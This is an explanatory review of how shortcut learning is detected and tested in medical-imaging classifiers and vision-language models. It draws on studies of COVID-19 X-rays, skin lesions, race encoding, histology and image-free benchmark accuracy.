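The researchers also trained a GAN to make X-rays without COVID-19 look like X-rays with it, and the reverse. The GAN made the lungs more opaque, which is a genuine sign of the disease, but it also changed the letters and the edges of the image. This kind of GAN learns how two collections of images differ without using the classification networks, so the researchers ran the altered images through the original networks, which reliably assigned them to the opposite class. This confirmed that the GAN had changed features the networks relied on.

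Finally, the team edited X-rays by hand. When they swapped the left-right markers between an image with COVID-19 and one without, the predicted log-odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the first (dividing the odds by about 280) and rose by 13.85 for the second (multiplying them by about a million). Moving the shoulders to the top corners of an image, where they usually appeared in the COVID-19 collection, raised the log-odds by 6.57. As a control, the team repeated each edit with 1,000 random patches of the same size, and at most four had a larger effect.

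According to Physics World, the study's team audited hundreds of models, and the choice of network design made little difference.

DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the network's performance came from real signs of COVID-19. The network had lost half its performance in Spain, and some of the rest could have come from shortcuts. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both collections, so a shortcut based on either might keep working at a new hospital. The team did not measure how much these features contributed, so its conclusion is an inference.

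### Auditing skin-lesion classifiers with dermatologists

Heatmaps are poorly suited to skin images because several features that dermatologists look for can occupy the same spot. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues instead used counterfactual images in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*. The journal version is *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

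They audited five classifiers: two from academic research, two from smartphone apps and one modelled on a competition winner. For each classifier and each of two image collections, they trained a generator to turn an image into two versions, one that the classifier scored as benign and one that it scored as malignant. An earlier form of the technique could also change features that the classifier did not use, so the team modified the training to prevent this. Two dermatologists then independently examined thousands of these images and recorded how the two versions in each pair differed, without knowing which one the classifier had scored as malignant.

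Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier, and dermatologists also treat it as a sign of melanoma. One academic model reversed this association on images taken through a dermatoscope (a magnifying instrument), but it had not been trained on such images.

The dermatologists also found differences in the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the picture. Colour balance depends on the camera and lighting, so it is an obvious candidate for a shortcut. Surrounding skin is harder to judge because it may show sun damage, a real risk factor.

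These results show which features matter, but not how much. The researchers counted how often the dermatologists noticed a difference, and a change too subtle to notice could still have a large effect on the classifier. The researchers also discarded generated images that had visible artefacts or failed to change the classifier's answer, so the audit covers only what the generators could render well.

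### When nobody knows what the shortcut is

DeGrave's team had good reason to suspect the image source before they drew any heatmaps. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts to test whether explanations would reveal them without such a suspicion.

The experiments used hand X-rays sorted into five stages of bone development, knee X-rays sorted into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. Each experiment added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of a single class, which for the hands was children before puberty.

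To check that a model had learned the shortcut, the researchers added the signal to images that the model had placed in other classes. If the model then moved more than 85% of them to the class with the shortcut, they called it a spurious model. To count as normal, a model had to stay below 10% for every signal and class.

They then compared heatmaps in three ways, using a similarity score where 0.2–0.4 means weakly similar, 0.5–0.7 moderately similar, and above 0.75 highly similar.

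| Measure | Heatmaps compared | Meaning of a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal | The spurious model's map of an image with the signal, and an ideal map that highlights only the signal | The method can confirm a known shortcut |
| Cause for concern | Both models' maps of an image without the signal | The user gets no warning |
| False alarm | Both models' maps of an image with the signal | The map looks suspicious even when the model ignores the signal |

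For hand X-rays, four saliency methods gave these results:

| Measure and signal | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal, tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Known signal, blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern, tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm, tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |

In images with the tag, the maps highlighted it fairly well. They failed to highlight the blur, even though the researchers knew where it was.

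Guided Backpropagation looks best in the first row, but it also has the highest false-alarm score. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier work showing that methods of this type hardly respond to the weights in a network's later layers. If so, the method may highlight a tag because the tag has sharp edges.

False alarms were even worse for the dog photographs. With the input gradient, the normal models' maps matched the ideal "tag only" map slightly better than the spurious models' did (0.76 against 0.71). Anyone who saw such a map would wrongly conclude that the normal model used the tag.

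The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. They are below 0.4 for three of the four methods, so the two models' maps of ordinary images differed. But two normal models with different random starting weights would also produce somewhat different maps, and a developer who has only the suspect model has nothing to compare it with.

TCAV did better in one respect, detecting the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them and raising no false alarms, but it missed the blur. When the researchers tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, the scores for spurious and normal models did not differ detectably. An automated variant, which cuts images into segments and treats these as concepts, isolated the tag in only 25% of examples and did not work for stripes or blur.

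Ranking the training images could also confirm a shortcut, but only if the user started from a test image that contained it. One common quality check made the spurious models look better, because more of their top-ranked training images came from the correct class.

### What 200 people concluded from the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge dog-breed models with the help of explanations. About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts and told the other nothing. These are the median ratings:

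| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Ranked training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the spurious model. Without a warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered its rating only from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. People who saw ranked training images gave both models a 3, which suggests that the rankings made them more doubtful without helping them tell the models apart.

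The participants were not radiologists and the images were not medical, so the study is weak evidence of how clinicians would do with real patients. It is better evidence about developers who look through explanations for anything odd, as many teams do.

### The reply from Explainer Divergence Scores

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue that explanations contain more information about unknown shortcuts than Adebayo's results suggest. They first criticise the measures behind those results. In a test with artificial heatmaps, perfect maps scored 0.991 on the cause-for-concern measure and pure noise scored 0.996, so the measure barely distinguished the best possible method from a useless one.

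Their alternative replaces the human reader with a classifier:

1. Train 100 models that rely on a planted shortcut and 100 that don't.
2. Generate explanations from 70 models of each kind, and train a classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of model produced it.
3. Test the classifier on explanations from the remaining 30 models of each kind. Its accuracy is the score, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

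The score was 0.82 with perfect artificial heatmaps and 0.51 with noise. Cardozo and colleagues then tested real methods on two collections of simple computer-generated shapes, with a square, a stripe or random noise as the shortcut.

| Method | Scores on dSprites | Scores on 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps (Integrated Gradients) | 0.72–0.83 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Ranked training images | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.87 |
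| Extracted concepts | 0.71–0.74 | 0.57–0.72 |

All of these are above chance. On 3dshapes, the classifier identified the models with a shortcut at least 98% of the time, even from heatmaps of images that did not contain the signal and belonged to other classes. The researchers saw no obvious clue in those heatmaps.

The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Adebayo and colleagues showed that people don't notice an unknown shortcut in an explanation. Cardozo and colleagues agree that people often can't see the information, but add that a classifier can extract it.

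But that classifier had trained on explanations from dozens of models with the same planted shortcut. A hospital that doesn't suspect a particular shortcut has no such models to train on. The reply would be much stronger if a classifier trained on tags and stripes could also recognise a model that relied on blur. The classifier would also need to work on medical images, which are far more complex than coloured shapes.

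### Confirming a suspicion and finding an unknown shortcut

Each method can support a limited conclusion, and only if the user supplies the right material.

| Method | What the user has to supply | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP or LIME | Named features and a patient who has the suspected one | The feature changed this prediction, given the method's way of altering the inputs |
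| Saliency map | An image that contains the suspected mark | The output may depend on that location, although false alarms are common |
| TCAV | Example images of the concept | The score for a diagnosis rises as the internal features move towards the concept |
| Ranked training images | A test image that contains the mark | Training images with the same mark influenced the prediction |
| Counterfactual images | A realistic generator and experts to describe the changes | The changes together alter the prediction |
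| Sparse autoencoder | People to name the entries and a test that switches them off | The model represents the concept, and relies on it if the predictions change |

Someone who suspects that a model relies on the hospital tag knows which images to choose, which diagnosis to explain and where to look, and can check the answer by removing the tag, as DeGrave's team did with the left-right markers. Without that suspicion, they have to come across an image that contains the shortcut, notice it on the heatmap and recognise that it has no medical meaning. If a shortcut appears in 2% of images, someone viewing 50 random heatmaps has a 36% chance of never seeing it.

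Hinns and Martens use software to divide each image into named parts, average the saliency within each part, and combine the results over many images. In a test with watermarks in random corners of zebra photographs, the watermark had an average saliency of 0.0135, compared with 0.0051 for the mane. This method can expose a rare shortcut that hardly affects accuracy. But the software has to recognise the shortcut as a separate part of the image, so it would probably miss a blurred background.

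Counterfactual images and sparse autoencoders are the most promising methods for finding a shortcut that nobody listed in advance, because neither starts from a named concept. Adebayo's experiment included neither, so there is no comparable measure of how often they would reveal a planted tag or blur to someone who did not expect it. Until such a test exists, developers are better off starting from the attributes the data audit flagged and using explanations to check them one by one. Heatmaps that show nothing suspicious are weak evidence that a model has no shortcut.

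## Testing whether a trained model relies on a shortcut

When an audit flags an attribute such as the hospital, developers have to find out whether the trained model's predictions depend on it. It is easier to test whether the model's internal features contain information about the attribute, and researchers have sometimes treated the result as evidence of reliance.

### What a probe can detect

The last layer of a typical image network computes a disease score as a weighted sum of the network's internal features. To build a probe, researchers freeze the rest of the trained network, replace the last layer, and train the new layer to predict the attribute. If the probe's AUC on new patients is well above 0.5, the features contain information about the attribute.

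An invented network with two features shows why the model may still not use this information. Let d be the strength of the signs of disease in an image, and let a be +1 at hospital A and −1 at hospital B. The features are h₁ = d + a and h₂ = d − a. A probe that calculates h₁ − h₂ = 2a identifies the hospital every time. The model's own last layer might calculate either of these scores:

| Disease score | In terms of d and a | Depends on the hospital? |
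|---|---|---|
| h₁ + h₂ | 2d | No |
| 3h₁ + h₂ | 4d + 2a | Yes |

The probe gives the same result for both models because it learns its own weights and doesn't use the ones that produce the diagnosis. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021) compares a probe to a diagnostic test with perfect sensitivity and unknown specificity. If a probe fails to predict the attribute, that is good evidence that the last layer doesn't use it, but a successful probe doesn't show whether the layer does.

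### Recovering race from X-rays

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The AUC was 0.91–0.99 on X-rays, 0.87–0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms, although radiologists generally consider the task impossible.

The researchers could not find the source of the signal. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the recorded diagnoses reached at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body size together reached 0.65. The networks still predicted race better than chance after the researchers shrank the X-rays to 4 × 4 pixels, and they often did almost as well with one ninth of an image as with the whole. Race may be harder to predict from other kinds of image. In ultrasound videos of the heart, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical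 imaging* reports weaker predictions that transferred poorly between institutions and seemed to come from known confounders.

An earlier version of the X-ray study, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), also probed a network trained only to detect disease. The probe recovered race with AUCs of 0.80 for Asian, 0.86 for Black and 0.84 for White patients. The researchers concluded that such networks probably learn cues related to race and use them in their decisions.

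Glocker and colleagues tested this reasoning by attaching the same kind of probe to four networks, two of which had never seen a medical image. These are the AUCs for recovering race in CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays:

| What the frozen network had learned | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, from all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease, from White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
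| Objects in everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

A network trained on everyday photographs can't have learned to diagnose patients by race, yet the probe predicted race as well from its features as from those of the disease models. Researchers who report a probe result should therefore also report results from the same probe on an untrained network and on one trained for an unrelated task. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that their disease models used race, but they warn that their methods could miss a weak dependence.

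Newer models also encode demographics. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that a large chest X-ray model encoded race to a much greater degree than radiologists could recognise it. In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) released software that combines more than 20 detection methods. It flagged sex, age and race in all seven networks they examined on CheXpert. The software defines a shortcut as information about the attribute that remains in the features once the label is known. This definition describes encoding, so a positive result has the same weakness as a probe. Three of the methods also reported a shortcut every time on artificial data that had none. Of the remaining 10 methods, only 3 to 5 detected sex.

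### Probes at different depths in MedCLIP

Researchers can also place probes at several depths in a network. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) attached 17 probes to the image half of MedCLIP, a model that learned to match chest X-rays with medical text. These probes predicted disease instead of the attribute. The team measured each probe's confidence as the distance between its predicted probability and 0.5, and compared confidence for patients with and without a suspected shortcut. In earlier experiments with artificial shortcuts, marks in one place had raised confidence in late layers, while noise spread over the whole image had raised it in early ones.

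For collapsed lungs, confidence stayed low until the 13th of 16 blocks and then rose, which fits a localised shortcut such as a chest drain. But confidence rose to similar levels in patients with a collapsed lung but no drain, so the late rise could also come from real signs of disease. In a second dataset, confidence rose early when the team compared two makes of scanner, but the test data included only four patients with collapsed lungs for one of the makes.

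The drain labels were also poor. Another network had supplied them for patients without a collapsed lung, and it marked 46% of their test images as showing a drain. When Pedersen and colleagues looked at five images, they found drains in three that the network had labelled as having none. Their results are a reason to test whether MedCLIP relies on drains, but they don't establish that it does.

### Changing how strongly a model encodes an attribute

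Researchers can test for use more directly by changing how much information about the attribute a model contains and checking whether its behaviour changes too. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, developed a method for attributes such as age, which can be both a real risk factor and a shortcut. They count an effect of the attribute as a shortcut if it makes performance less equal between groups without considerably improving it overall. The steps are:

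1. Add a second output to the disease model that predicts the attribute from the same internal features.
2. During training, update the shared features with the gradient of the disease error plus λ times the gradient of the attribute error. A positive λ makes the features encode the attribute more strongly. A negative λ reverses the gradient and removes information about the attribute.
3. Train many versions. Brown and colleagues used 25 values of λ and five random starting points for each, which makes 125 models.
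4. Freeze each model and use a new probe to measure how well its features encode the attribute.
5. Measure how unequally each model performs across the attribute, and discard models that are too inaccurate to be useful.
6. Calculate the rank correlation ρ between encoding and unequal performance across the remaining models.

The team measured how unequally the model performed across ages with two logistic regressions, one for patients who have the disease and one for those who don't. Each estimates how the chance of a positive prediction changes with age. Separation, s, is the average size of the two age coefficients, and it is 0 when neither group shows a trend with age. A ten-year difference in age changes the odds of a positive prediction by a factor of about e^(10s).

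The team applied the method to chest X-rays showing pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), and to photographs of acne.

| Condition and attribute | Training data | Measure of encoding | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion and age | Original | Probe's error in years | −0.224 |
| Effusion and age | Biased | Probe's error in years | −0.668 |
| Effusion and age | Balanced | Probe's error in years | 0.116 (not significant) |
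| Cardiomegaly and race | Original | Probe's AUC | 0.469 |
| Acne and age | Original | Probe's error in years | −0.177 (not significant) |

The signs differ because encoding is measured by error for age and by AUC for race. A larger error in years means that the features contain less information about age, so a negative ρ means that models with more information about age treat patients of different ages less equally. A higher AUC means that the features contain more information about race, so a positive ρ indicates a shortcut for race.

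In the original data, patients with effusion were on average only three years older than those without, and the correlation was weak. The researchers created the biased data by leaving out some older patients without effusion and some younger patients with it until the gap was about 11 years. The correlation became much stronger. When they balanced the ages, the correlation disappeared, and the average AUC was almost the same as on the original data (0.883 compared with 0.882).

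These experiments also show that a probe reveals little on its own. Brown and colleagues selected models whose probes predicted age with an error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. The disparity was a 1.6% change in odds per decade of age for models trained on balanced data and a 47% change for those trained on biased data. If a model detects 80% of effusions at one age, a 47% rise in the odds would mean it detects about 85% in patients ten years older.

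Acne is a more difficult case. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, and the model encoded age strongly. It missed acne more often in older patients, with a separation of 0.058 to 0.076, compared with 0.038 for the biased effusion models. But changing the encoding of age had no significant effect on this inequality. Brown and colleagues suggest that acne may look different in older patients, or that its labels may be less reliable.

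The correlation for acne (−0.177, p = 0.07) is so close to the one for effusion (−0.224, p = 0.02) that chance could easily explain the difference. The test found no clear shortcut for acne, but the model may still use one.

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) seems to give more support to probes. For five combinations of chest X-ray finding and attribute, it reports correlations of 0.59 to 0.82 between how well a probe recovered the attribute and how unequally the model missed disease across groups. The two results are compatible because Yang and colleagues compared models trained on the same dataset, where the association between attribute and disease was fixed. The 1.6% and 47% come from datasets with different associations. A developer with one model and one probe result can't tell how unequal the model's performance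 will be.

Shortcut Testing detects whether a shortcut is present but does not measure its effect. The correlation can be misleading if λ changes the encoding only slightly or if some groups are small. The method also requires the original training data and dozens of training runs, so a hospital that has bought a finished model can't use it. The hospital can still run most of the remaining tests, which need only labelled patients and the model's predictions.

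### Separating patients by the attribute

In a stratified evaluation, the evaluator divides the test patients into groups with the same value of the attribute and measures performance within each. For an attribute with two values, such as device 1 and device 2, it helps to calculate four AUCs. Let A₁₂ be the probability that the model ranks a random ill patient from device 1 above a random healthy patient from device 2, and define A₁₁, A₂₁ and A₂₂ in the same way. If p is the share of ill patients who come from device 1 and q is the share of healthy patients who do, then

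AUC = pq A₁₁ + p(1 − q) A₁₂ + (1 − p)q A₂₁ + (1 − p)(1 − q) A₂₂

A₁₁ and A₂₂ are the AUCs within each device. They don't change if a model adds the same amount to every score from device 1, because patients within each device keep the same ranking, so these two AUCs can't detect that shortcut. It appears instead as a gap between A₁₂ and A₂₁. A gap can also arise if patients examined on device 1 are more severely ill, so the evaluator has to rule that out.

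Evaluators should also compare error rates between devices at the threshold clinicians will use. Patients examined with device 1 could receive far more false alarms than those examined with the other device, even if the AUC is the same for both.

The histology study by Dawood and colleagues shows how much a score can depend on an associated trait. One task was to predict mutations in BRAF, a cancer gene, from microscope images of bowel tumours. These mutations often occur with microsatellite instability, which results from faulty DNA repair. According to the University of Warwick, a model can learn the combination of the two traits instead of signs specific to BRAF.

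To see how far this could raise the score, suppose that 200 of 1,000 tumours have the instability, and that 100 of these and 40 of the other 800 carry the mutation. A model that detects only the instability would have an AUC of 0.80 for the mutation over all tumours, but 0.50 among tumours with the instability and 0.50 among those without it. Such a model could harm patients, because doctors use immunotherapy for tumours with the instability and drugs that block BRAF for tumours with the mutation.

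In replies to reviewers, published in Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File*, the researchers say that the AUC for BRAF dropped substantially within groups defined by instability. They give exact figures for TP53, another cancer gene, in tumours of the womb lining. The models in this table trained on one public collection, and the team then tested them on a second:

| Model | First collection, all tumours | First collection, high-grade only | Second collection, all tumours | Second collection, high-grade only |
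|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts TP53 only | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Predicts several traits together | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

A tumour's grade describes how abnormal its cells look. High-grade tumours were more likely to have TP53 mutations in the first collection but less likely to have them in the second. A model that relied on signs of high grade would therefore do worse in the second collection.

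Another TP53 model scored 0.70 on high-grade tumours in the first collection and 0.36 in the second, which is worse than guessing. The changed association with grade should not cause this on its own, because all of these tumours were high-grade. The association with some other trait may also have reversed, or the group may have been too small for a reliable score.

A lower AUC within a group doesn't prove that the model uses a shortcut, because high-grade tumours may be harder to tell apart and grade carries real medical information. But pathologists already record the grade, so a useful model has to provide information beyond it, and on some tasks the models were only a few percentage points more accurate than grade alone. Evaluators should report the score of a simple baseline like this beside the model's score.

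The team also checked whether patient demographics could explain the drops. Among White patients with breast cancer, the AUC for oestrogen receptor status dropped similarly, from 0.85 overall to 0.66 in grade 1 tumours.

### Test sets with a controlled correlation

An evaluator can also vary the association between the attribute and the disease in the test data. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) does this for models meant to detect peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs, from photoacoustic images. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into tissue and records the resulting sound waves.

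The images came from two devices of the same make and model. The researchers corrected the known faults of each device, such as broken sensors, but a network could still identify which device an image came from with an AUC of 1.0. It reached 0.98 on patches of 3 × 3 mm, about 1% of the image, when the patches included several wavelengths of light.

The team measured the association between device and disease with the phi coefficient, φ, which runs from −1 to 1. If half the patients are ill and half come from each device, φ is the proportion of ill patients who come from device 1 minus the proportion of healthy patients who do. For example, if 75% of ill patients and 25% of healthy ones come from device 1, φ is 0.5.

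Models trained with φ = −0.5 did well on test sets with the same or a stronger association, but their AUC fell steadily as the association weakened and then reversed. Models trained with φ = 0 performed about equally well on every test set. When device and disease matched perfectly in training, the model gave every patient from one device a positive result and every patient from the other a negative one, so the gaps between devices in sensitivity (the share of ill patients detected) and specificity (the share of healthy patients cleared) both reached the maximum of 1.

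The formula for the four AUCs gives the same kind of curve without new test sets. Suppose a model has A₁₁ = A₂₂ = 0.75, A₁₂ = 0.95 and A₂₁ = 0.40.

| φ in the test data | p | q | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.57 |

Every row uses the same patients and scores, and only the mix changes. A developer who reported 0.84 from a random split would have no warning that performance could fall to 0.57 at a hospital with the opposite association.

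### Matched patients

Stratifying by several attributes at once soon leaves too few patients in each group. Matching reduces this problem by pairing each ill patient with a healthy one who has similar values for all the suspected attributes. If exact matches are scarce, evaluators can train a model to predict the disease from the attributes alone and pair patients with similar predicted risks.

Badgeley and colleagues used this kind of balancing in their 2019 hip fracture study. The AUC of their image network fell from 0.78 on a random test set to 0.67 when they balanced fracture risk across patient traits such as age and sex. It fell to 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58) when they also balanced risk across hospital-process attributes such as the scanner.

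The network had therefore relied mainly on features associated with the patient and the hospital's procedures. The interval does not rule out a weak ability to detect the fracture itself. Balancing also makes the task harder, because a healthy patient whose doctor ordered an urgent X-ray may resemble a fracture patient more than a typical healthy patient does.

Matching can also help show why a model performs unequally between groups. Glocker and colleagues set a threshold at which their model wrongly labelled 20% of ill patients as having no finding. In one dataset, the rate for Black patients was about 5 percentage points higher. The team then resampled the test patients so that racial groups had similar ages and rates of disease, and the error rate moved close to 20% in every group. Much of the gap therefore came from the mix of patients rather than from how the model treated race. The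 model would still miss disease more often in Black patients at a hospital with the original mix.

For pleural effusion, the differences remained after resampling, and in one dataset the model was worse at detecting it in Black patients. The researchers could not identify the cause. One possibility they suggest is errors in the labels, which resampling can't correct.

### Edited images

If an evaluator adds or removes only the suspected shortcut, any change in the prediction comes from that edit. To test a skin classifier, they can photograph a mole before and after drawing on the surrounding skin with a surgical marker. To test a chest X-ray model, they can digitally remove a drain from some images and add one to others.

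Each image serves as its own comparison, so this test needs far fewer patients than a stratified evaluation. Suppose that adding a drain to 50 images raises the model's predicted log-odds of a collapsed lung by 1.2 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 3.3. If the standard deviation is 1.5, the standard error is 1.5 / √50 = 0.21, so the effect is clear even in this small sample.

Removing a drain from an image can leave blurred edges or an unnatural texture, and the model may respond to those rather than to the drain's absence. Evaluators should make control edits of the same size elsewhere in the image, as DeGrave and colleagues did with random patches in their COVID-19 study. They should also test both adding and removing a drain. If adding one raises the score but removing one doesn't change it, the model may be reacting to traces of the editing.

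For attributes that can't be edited out of an image, such as a patient's sex in a brain scan, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* compares saliency maps from three networks: the model under test, a disease model trained on balanced data, and a network trained to predict the attribute. The method divides the images into regions and ranks them by average saliency for each network. If the tested model's ranking resembles the attribute predictor's more than the balanced model's ranking can account for, the tested model may be using the same cues as the attribute predictor.

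This comparison works across a whole dataset and needs no visible mark, but it depends on saliency maps, which may not be faithful. Two networks can also use the same region for different reasons.

### Subgroups that nobody labelled

A model can fail in a subgroup that isn't recorded in the metadata. Pedersen and colleagues cite an experiment by Oakden-Rayner's group in which a network detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.940 in images with chest drains and 0.770 in images without. The overall score didn't show that the network was weaker on patients without a drain, including those not yet treated.

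The size of such a gap depends on the comparison group. If evaluators have drain labels only for ill patients, they must compare ill patients with drains against all healthy patients, and a model that detects drains will do well. If the healthy patients also have drains, detecting the drain doesn't help. Pedersen and colleagues had drain labels for both groups, and their probe scored 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. The different comparison, the different model and errors in the labels may all contribute to the smaller gap.

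Slice discovery methods search for failing subgroups automatically. Cajas and colleagues name GEORGE and Domino as examples. Generally, the evaluator groups patients whose images have similar internal features, finds the groups with the most errors, and asks a clinician what the images in each group have in common. If most of the missed cases in one group have no drain, the evaluator can label drains in the full test set and run a stratified evaluation.

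A search like this will always find a worst group. If an evaluator tests 40 groups at the usual 5% significance level, about two will look abnormal by chance. The evaluator should therefore confirm each finding on patients whose data were not used in the search. The methods also miss subgroups that the network's features don't separate.

### How many patients each group needs

The number of ill patients in the smallest group usually limits a stratified evaluation. A standard formula gives these approximate 95% margins for an AUC of 0.80 in a group with 1,000 healthy patients:

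| Ill patients in the group | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 4 | ±0.26 |
| 10 | ±0.17 |
| 50 | ±0.07 |
| 200 | ±0.04 |

Pedersen and colleagues had four patients with collapsed lungs for one make of scanner and 78 for the other. They report an AUC of 0.852 for the first make and 0.801 for the second, but the first figure is too uncertain for a comparison. With only four ill patients, the approximation gives an upper limit above 1, which is impossible for an AUC, so the approximation is not valid here.

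Comparing a model's AUC between two groups takes more patients than measuring it in one. With 50 ill patients in each group, the AUCs have to differ by about 0.11 before the difference is statistically significant. A real difference of 0.05 would usually go undetected.

When groups are small, evaluators can average their AUCs, weighting each by the number of pairs of ill and healthy patients in the group. The average shows whether the model works among comparable patients, but it can hide a failure in one group.

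### A procedure for testing a finished model

1. For each attribute that the audit flagged, write down how large a drop in performance would be unacceptable, before looking at any results.
2. Count the ill and healthy patients in every group. If a group is too small to detect that drop, collect more patients or record the attribute as untested.
3. Calculate the AUC within and between groups, and the error rates in each group at the planned threshold.
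4. Give a simple baseline, such as age or tumour grade alone, the same tests.
5. Recalculate the AUC with the association between attribute and disease removed and then reversed.
6. Match patients on all the suspected attributes together.
7. Add and remove any shortcut that can be edited, with control edits for comparison.
8. If the model's internal features are available, search for failing subgroups, and confirm them on new patients.
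9. If performance is unequal and the training data are available, use Shortcut Testing to find out whether the encoding of the attribute contributes to it.

### What a negative result leaves open

If a test finds no difference, the evaluator should report the confidence interval along with the result. An interval from −0.02 to 0.03 makes a large effect of that attribute unlikely, but one from −0.15 to 0.20 is consistent with no effect or a large one in either direction.

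Even a precise result applies only to the attribute tested. A model that ignores the scanner may still rely on the hospital's image compression, or on a combination of age and department that no single comparison reveals. Mistakes in the labels can also hide a problem. If doctors at both hospitals miss the same disease in the same kinds of patients, a model that makes the same mistakes will look accurate in every group.

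Some shortcuts can't show up in the test data. If every test image comes from the same make of scanner, no analysis of those images can show how the model's predictions would change on images from another make.

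## Testing models that answer questions about medical images

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. General-purpose models such as GPT-6, Claude and Gemini can answer questions about almost any medical image, while models such as MedGemma have extra training on medical data. Most of the earlier tests assume a classifier with one task and known training data. The companies behind the largest models don't release their training data, so a hospital can't audit it for shortcuts or check whether it contains the questions in a public benchmark. Each model also handles many tasks, so good results on chest X-rays are weak evidence of how well it interprets skin photographs.

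A model can use the wording of a question as a shortcut. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, points out that a question such as "Is there a polyp?" is statistical evidence of a polyp, because questions in the training data tend to name findings that are present. The model can also write out reasons for its answer. Evaluators have to test these reasons too, because they are generated text, even though they read like an explanation.

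### Changing one part of the input

Evaluators can run most of these tests without access to the model's internal features, by changing one part of the input and comparing the answers.

| Change | Result to expect if the model uses the image | Other explanations for a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the image | The model reports that the image is missing, or its accuracy falls to chance | The text may contain enough information to answer |
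| Swap in an image that supports another option | The answer changes to that option | The patient's written history may still fit the old answer |
| Reorder the answer options | The same answer under its new letter | Some answers vary from run to run |
| Replace the wrong options | The same answer | The new options may be harder to rule out |
| Erase the finding from the image | "Yes" changes to "no" | The edit may leave other signs of the disease |
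| Ask for the reasoning | The reasons change when the image does | Two images may share the same features |

Researchers can test whether a model uses an image by replacing it with a blank one. *PSF-Med* (2026) tried both a plain white square and random noise, and the results differed by less than 2%. MedGemma-27B gave the same answer without the original image 84–89% of the time. It also rarely changed its answer when the researchers reworded a question, but this may not count in its favour as it normally would, because a model that ignores the image can easily be consistent.

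### Accuracy without the image

In 2025, researchers at Microsoft ran six stress tests on the leading models. They first removed the images from questions published by two medical journals, *JAMA* and *NEJM*. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 87% to 83% on the *JAMA* questions and from 81% to 68% on the *NEJM* ones. These small drops don't prove much, because clinicians who reviewed the benchmarks judged that most *JAMA* questions could be answered from the text.

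For the second test, the team selected *NEJM* questions that require the image. Random guessing would score 20%. In another test, they replaced the image with one that supported a different option. They took lower accuracy after the swap to mean that the models had failed to update their answers, which only makes sense if the option supported by the new image counts as correct.

| Model | With image | Without image | Before swap | After swap |
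|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% | 83.3% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 37.1% | 80.8% | 47.5% |
| o3 | 61.7% | 37.7% | 76.7% | 52.5% |
| o4-mini | 58.9% | 33.7% | 71.7% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4o | 46.3% | 3.4% | 36.7% | 41.7% |

GPT-4o scored lowest without images because it usually refused to answer. Refusing was the right response, so evaluators should count refusals separately from wrong answers.

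The other four models did much better than chance. GPT-5 scored 46 points above chance with the image and 18 points above chance without it, so about 38% of its advantage over guessing did not require the image. Part of the advantage without the image came from the answer options. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options, GPT-5's accuracy without images dropped to chance, 20%. Its accuracy with images rose from 66% to 91%, probably because the new options were easier to rule out by looking at the image.

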